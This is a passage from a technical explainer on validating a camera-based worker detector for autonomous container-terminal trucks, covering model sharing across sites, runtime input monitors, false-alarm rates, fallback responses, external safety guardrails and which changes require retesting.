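The engineers could train a separate head for the second terminal or improve one model for both. Separate heads can fit local conditions closely, and changing one would not affect the other. But each head would need its own tests, and fine-tuning the backbone for one site could make it less robust in new conditions.

A shared model can learn from rare events at every site. For example, a training set pooled from three similar terminals is much less likely to lack footage of workers in reflective capes. But a weakness in the shared model would affect all three terminals, and an improvement for one could cause new misses at another.

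Pathology offers some support for a shared model, provided that training specifically teaches it to ignore differences between sites. Henriksen and colleagues kept the foundation model frozen and trained only the head, using tissue that they had scanned on several machines. They added two terms to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + *λ* × (feature loss + prediction loss)

The feature loss falls when the head produces similar internal features for the same tissue on different scanners and different features for different patients. The prediction loss falls when the final scores for the same tissue agree. The weight *λ* sets how much this consistency counts relative to correct classification.

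They tested the result on slides from a separate clinical trial, including slides of the same tumours prepared by laboratories in the UK and Norway. For six of the eight foundation models, ordinary heads classified different slides from the same patient consistently in 90 to 93 percent of comparisons. The new training raised this above 95 percent for all six. On another task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the head on Virchow2 became more consistent and its AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73. But accuracy fell if *λ* was too high, and the best value ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks, so an operator would need separate data to choose it.

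Few institutions have the data and computers to train a large encoder, as *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* points out, so changing only the head is useful. Fine-tuning a published encoder is more practical than training one. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's features grouped tissue from five Dutch hospitals mainly by hospital before fine-tuning and by whether it contained cancer afterwards, although none of those hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

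That is evidence that one model can become more robust at sites it has not seen. Four of the paper's authors work for Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models, so independent tests would be valuable. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar improvements of 0.05 to 0.37 on the same index. The gains were incomplete, however, and the original Phikon reached only 0.63 in the experiments by Filiot and colleagues.

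Over a few nights, the engineers could create similar pairs of images by filming volunteers at the first terminal under normal light, then dimming the floodlights to the second terminal's level and filming them again in the same positions. They could then train the head to give the same answer for both images in each pair. They would also need a similar ratio of worker images to empty-lane images from each terminal, so that the head could not use the lighting to guess whether a worker was present.

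A shared detector is the better starting point for this operator because the operator's tasks and cameras are similar and its dataset is small. The rule about drivers in parked vehicles can go into separate software at each terminal. A separate model would be worth the extra testing if the second terminal used thermal cameras, or if a shared detector kept missing people there after training on local footage.

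## Monitoring in service and controlling changes

The second terminal can open because its trucks stop when it rains at night, and a rain gauge and a clock can trigger that stop. No such instrument can detect a new kind of clothing or a scratched lens. For conditions nobody has listed, engineers can add a runtime monitor that compares each camera image with images from normal operation. They also need rules for handling changes, because every test result so far applies only to one set of weights, one type of camera and one period of footage.

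### How an input monitor works

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor that needs no access to the perception model it protects:

1. A pre-trained image encoder turns each of the perception model's training images into a list of features, *f*.
2. Engineers fit a density model, which describes where those features are common and where they are rare.
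3. In service, the monitor calculates the density at each new image's features and uses it as a familiarity score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the monitor flags the image.

The fastest of the five methods they tested measures only how closely *f* points in the same direction as the average of all the training features. This can work badly if normal images form separate groups, such as day and night, because the average may resemble neither. A Gaussian mixture model handles several groups by adding up bell-shaped clouds:

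*p*(*f*) = Σₖ *π*ₖ *N*(*f* | *μ*ₖ, *Σ*ₖ)

Cloud *k* has its centre at *μ*ₖ, a spread of *Σ*ₖ and a share *π*ₖ of the data. A normalising flow is more flexible. It learns a reversible function *g* that reshapes the features into one standard bell curve, and then calculates:

*p*(*f*) = *N*(*g*(*f*) | 0, *I*) × |det *J*(*f*)|

The last factor corrects for how much *g* stretches the space around *f*. Of the other two methods, one averages the similarity to every training image and the other draws a boundary around the normal features.

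The engineers also have to decide what counts as normal. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that it is generally unclear which data to check an image against. The terminal's detector was trained on 1.689 billion web images and 8,000 yard images, but the operator has only the yard images. A monitor fitted to those may flag scenes that pre-training has taught the backbone to handle well.

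### How well foundation models detect unfamiliar scenes

Keser and colleagues combined the five methods with 19 backbones from CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. In most tests, the normal images were German street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The abnormal images included real roads with lost cargo and other small obstacles (the Lost and Found dataset) and street scenes with artificial objects, fog, rain or lens flare. For real fog, night, rain and snow, they used the ACDC dataset and treated its clear-weather images as normal.

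They report the false-positive rate at 95 percent true positives, counting a normal image as a positive. This is the share of abnormal images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of normal images, so lower is better. Other papers count an error as the positive, and "false-positive rate" then means the share of good frames that cause false alarms.

The table gives the percentage of Lost and Found images that each monitor wrongly accepted.

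| Backbone | Similarity to all images | Similarity to average | Boundary | Gaussian mixture | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x64 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 37 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 49 | 59 | 56 | 45 | 59 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 30 | 37 | 63 | 39 | 46 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 47 | 52 | 54 | 32 | 16 |

The best density method depends on the backbone. Replacing the Gaussian mixture with a flow halved Grounding DINO's rate but raised CLIP's from 23 to 37 percent. The flow was CLIP's best method for artificial objects, however, so the ranking also changed with the data. An operator that changes its monitor's backbone therefore has to choose the density method again, using its own images.

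Grounding DINO with a flow accepted none of the images with artificial raindrops on the lens, but it accepted 35 percent of ACDC's rain images, which mostly show wet roads. This is a concern for the second terminal, where the known weakness is night rain. DINOv2 did worse, accepting 58 percent of the rain images and 46 percent of the real fog images. Its pre-training data included Cityscapes and ACDC, and its training rewards features that stay stable when an image's appearance changes. Such features may help a detector find objects in fog but make the fog itself harder to detect. The benchmark did not include DINOv3, the yard's backbone, which could have the same problem when used as a monitor.

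Broad pre-training helped, since the same SwinB architecture accepted 44 percent of the Lost and Found images when trained only on ImageNet, instead of 16 percent. However, Grounding DINO's SwinB encoder processed only 16 full-size images a second on an A40, a data-centre processor, so a truck would probably have to shrink the images or check only some of them.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

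In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a monitor may detect: input from outside the operational design domain, input unlike the training data, and signs that the model's output is wrong. They built a simple monitor for each and tested them on a YOLO model that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft.

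The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range. The second flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third compared the model's internal values with those from correct detections. Without a monitor, the model made an error on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Correctly handled images rejected, as a share of all images |
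|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| Training data | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Model's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

A monitor that rejected 20 percent of images at random would catch about 20 percent of the errors. The first two monitors did hardly better, while the third caught almost twice as many errors as chance. An alarm raised outside the operating domain can still justify a stop even if the model is right, because the safety case contains no evidence for those conditions.

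With heavy artificial fog, the runway model was still correct on 71 percent of images. The training-data monitor caught 96 percent of the errors, but it also rejected nearly all the images that the model had handled correctly. These false alarms made up 67 percent of the whole set. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warned in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that familiar images can produce errors too, since even the training data often contains images that the model gets wrong.

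Familiarity does carry some information about errors. Keser and colleagues trained segmentation models on German streets and tested them on images from India. When they kept only the most familiar quarter of the images, one model's score rose from 43.6 to 49.4. However, a truck cannot discard three-quarters of its camera images.

Detecting a missed person directly is harder still. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to find frames in which a lidar detector had missed at least one road user. When set to catch 95 percent of these frames, a monitor that used one frame at a time raised false alarms on 82 percent of the error-free frames. Using four frames reduced this to 76 percent.

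The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score in the frame. At the terminal, a confident detection of one worker would not show whether the detector had missed a second worker crouching nearby.

### How many alarms a truck would raise

If the terminal's monitor checks 10 frames a second from each truck, it checks 36,000 frames per truck every hour. If it also flags 5 percent of normal frames, as in the benchmark, it would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour for one truck and 18,000 for ten.

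Most alarms would also be false. If 1 frame in 1,000 is abnormal and the monitor detects 84 percent of these, it raises about 30 correct alarms an hour along with the 1,800 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 60 is correct.

Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the frames were independent. Consecutive frames look alike, so a shadow that causes one flag will probably cause another. If the frames were independent, the chance that three particular normal frames all cause a flag would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If instead the monitor has a 90 percent chance of flagging the next frame after flagging a normal one, the 1,800 flags come in about 180 runs with an average length of ten frames.

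| Flags required in a row | False alarms an hour, independent frames | False alarms an hour, correlated frames | Distance travelled at 5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 | 1.5 metres |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 | 2.5 metres |
| 10 | Almost none | 70 | 5 metres |

When frames are correlated, even requiring ten flags in a row leaves more than one false alarm a minute, and the truck travels 5 metres before it reacts. Waiting also makes the monitor less likely to react to something brief, such as a flash of glare. Waiting does less harm with fog, which lasts for many frames.

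The engineers could instead change the threshold so that the monitor raises fewer alarms. To limit false alarms to one per truck in an eight-hour shift, the monitor would have to accept all but 1 in 288,000 normal frames. The benchmark's figures are for a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal frames, so they don't show how many abnormal images would pass at the new threshold.

A rule about the detector's output over time may cause fewer false alarms. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested one in a driving simulator. While a pedestrian was within 30 metres, the detector had to report them with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The detector broke this rule 31 times in 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures.

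The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which supports an upper limit of 3.6 percent on the false-alarm rate. If each of the terminal's 400 daily encounters resembled one scenario, that limit would allow 14 false alarms a day. The rule works best after the detector has found a person at least once, because a person it never reports has no track that could be lost.

At the terminal, the scanner can help with this. If it registers an object in the truck's path within 12 metres, the camera model must report something there within half a second. Yang and Wang write such rules in temporal logic:

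G(*C* → F[0, Δ*t*] *R*)

Whenever the scanner detects a person (*C*), the camera must report one (*R*) within 0.5 seconds (Δ*t*). This rule cannot reveal when both devices miss a person.

### What the truck does after an alarm

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, which may be another AI model or, more robustly, a simpler controller without AI.

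| Alarm at the terminal | Response | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | Drive slowly to the nearest safe bay and stop | The rain has ended and the lane is dry |
| Unfamiliar images for one second | Reduce to half speed | 30 seconds without a flag |
| Scanner registers an object that the camera does not report | Brake immediately | An attendant confirms that the lane is clear |
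| Camera images stop arriving | Stop | A technician has found the fault |

At half speed, a person must be visible from 5.75 metres away instead of 12. Handing over to a remote attendant cannot replace braking, because a truck at full speed covers 12 metres in 2.4 seconds. Stopping also carries risks if another truck is following closely or the lane crosses an emergency route, so the engineers have to choose the stopping places in advance.

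The laser scanner is the simpler channel, with a fixed braking rule, but it may miss 1 person in 10,000. If false alarms kept the trucks from using the camera in 5 percent of encounters, people would go undetected in 1 encounter in 200,000, which is 50 times the joint target, even if the camera never failed the rest of the time.

During an alarm, the trucks should therefore keep braking for anyone the camera detects and drive slowly enough to be safe even if it detects nobody. The monitor should not share the detector's backbone, since both could fail on the same image. In the runway test, the monitor that used the model's internal values caught 20 percent of errors on the original images but only 6 percent under the heaviest artificial noise.

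### Whether safety belongs inside the model

The arrangement at the terminal keeps the final safeguard outside the camera model. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that every robot with a foundation model needs this kind of separation. They propose one layer that monitors perception, planning and control, and another that can reject a plan or override a command. Engineers could verify and update these layers separately, and the robot could not bypass them.

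They also argue that different hazards need different safeguards. A filter that prevents collisions cannot recognise that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a model that can recognise that danger may be too slow to prevent a collision. Datasets also rarely contain catastrophic failures, so models have few examples to learn from.

The opposing view is that developers should train safety into the model, so that safe behaviour does not depend on outside constraints. For the camera model, this could mean adding more crouching workers to the training data and penalising dangerous misses more heavily than harmless ones. A better detector prevents some failures that a guard could only react to. It also means the truck does not have to rely on a scanner that brakes for any object.

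Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that it provides no safeguard to stop a machine from acting on a wrong decision when the model meets a new hazard. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) reach a similar conclusion from work in therapy and schools, though they acknowledge that their framework gives no absolute guarantee.

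For physical hazards like those in the yard, Kim and colleagues have the stronger argument, provided that the outside safeguard is simple enough to verify. Better training can lower the camera's miss rate, but the operator can only claim a rate that its test encounters support. The operator can justify a fixed braking rule separately, using different evidence. A learned image monitor is also outside the model, but its error rate is as hard to establish as the camera's.

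### Which changes reopen which tests

The safety case covers one exact combination of components and settings. The engineers can record it by adding the converted program, the monitor's density model, the thresholds and the camera settings to the bill of materials that already lists the model files. Each truck checks these at startup and does not drive if anything differs.

The operator doesn't have to install a supplier's new version of the backbone. If it does, it is adopting a new model, even if the name has hardly changed. The existing head was trained on the old backbone's features, and the new backbone may arrange its features quite differently. The engineers would have to retrain the head, refit the monitor and repeat the tests. They should also run both versions on stored footage and look for people whom only the old version detected.

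If the supplier withdraws the model, the installed copy still works. The operator needs its own archive of the files and licence, and should find out why the supplier withdrew the model. If the reason was commercial, no tests need to be repeated. A licence dispute could force the operator to replace the model, and a safety defect needs immediate investigation.

**A defect in shared weights.** Suppose researchers discover that the backbone gives wet reflective fabric almost the same features as wet asphalt. Every truck at both terminals, and any monitor that uses the same weights, could then fail in the same way. The supplier of a publicly downloadable model may not know who uses it, so the operator should assign someone to watch for reports of such defects. The trucks would run at half speed in rain while the operator tests for the defect by having volunteers in reflective clothing walk past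 a parked truck. As with night rain, 149 independent passes without a miss would rule out a miss rate of 2 percent, but not one of 0.1 percent.

After replacing a camera, even with an identical one, a technician should check the new camera's angle, focus and exposure against marked targets, because a one-degree error in angle can violate the braking contract. A different model, or new firmware that changes how the camera processes images, requires a new miss-rate test.

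**Seasonal drift.** Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over periods of different lengths, because a lighting failure is sudden while plants around an agricultural robot change slowly. One technique they describe, the control chart, separates ordinary variation from a lasting change.

Suppose the monitor normally flags 5 percent of frames in a shift, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between shifts. Over a week of 14 shifts, the upper control limit is:

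5 + 3 × 1/√14 = 5.8 percent

If shifts vary independently, a single shift at 6 percent would be unremarkable, but a weekly average of 6 percent would be a reason to check for winter clothing, low sun or a worn lens.

The engineers should not refit the monitor to recent images automatically. If they refitted it every month, it would stop flagging winter conditions as unusual before anyone had tested the camera model in them.

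| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New backbone | Licence and file checks, functional analysis, miss rate at every site, joint failures, truck tests and monitor |
| New head on the same backbone | Miss rate at every site, joint failures and truck tests |
| New compiler or processor | Comparison with the previous version, timing, and miss rate on the new version |
| Withdrawal without a defect | None |
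| Reported defect in the weights | Staged tests of the affected condition, for both the detector and any related monitor |
| Identical camera | Angle, focus, exposure and a short drive past test dummies |
| Different camera | Distance errors, miss rate, joint failures and monitor |
| Seasonal drift | Miss rate in the new condition, then the monitor's threshold |
| New monitor threshold | False alarms, missed abnormal images and time spent in fallback |

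### Returning incidents to the safety case

Events recorded by the trucks can also be a reason to reopen the safety case. When a truck brakes for a worker whom only the scanner detected, it should save the sensor data from before and after the event, the model's output, the software version and any alarms. An engineer then checks whether the conditions were outside the operating domain, unfamiliar or ordinary. If they were outside the domain, such as rain at night, the rule for stopping had failed. A miss in ordinary conditions would cast more doubt on the miss-rate claim, because the tests should have covered them.

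Yang and Wang use logged violations to retrain the model, correct the rules and improve the response. In the two failures that their monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. They propose a new rule against this, but it depends on the object's true class, which is unknown when the truck is in service, so engineers could check the rule only in simulation or with labelled footage.

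Hodge and colleagues go further and say that after a lasting shift in the data, engineers should return to the system specification and update the operating domain and the safety case as well as the model. At the terminal, more people crouching to check container seals might require a new lane layout as well as more training images.

Counting incidents is a slow way to detect a decline in performance. A camera model that just meets its limit misses an average of 2.8 people a week at one terminal. If engineers investigated every week with seven or more misses, they would carry out about one unnecessary investigation a year, but if the miss rate doubled, they would investigate in only about one week in three. A single miss in a condition that the safety case treats as solved should therefore prompt an investigation, whatever the weekly count.

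The counts also leave out anyone whom both devices missed but who stepped aside in time, because no alarm sounds and the truck saves nothing. After the joint-failure tests end, staff should keep checking the overhead cameras at random times, including periods when no truck reported a problem.
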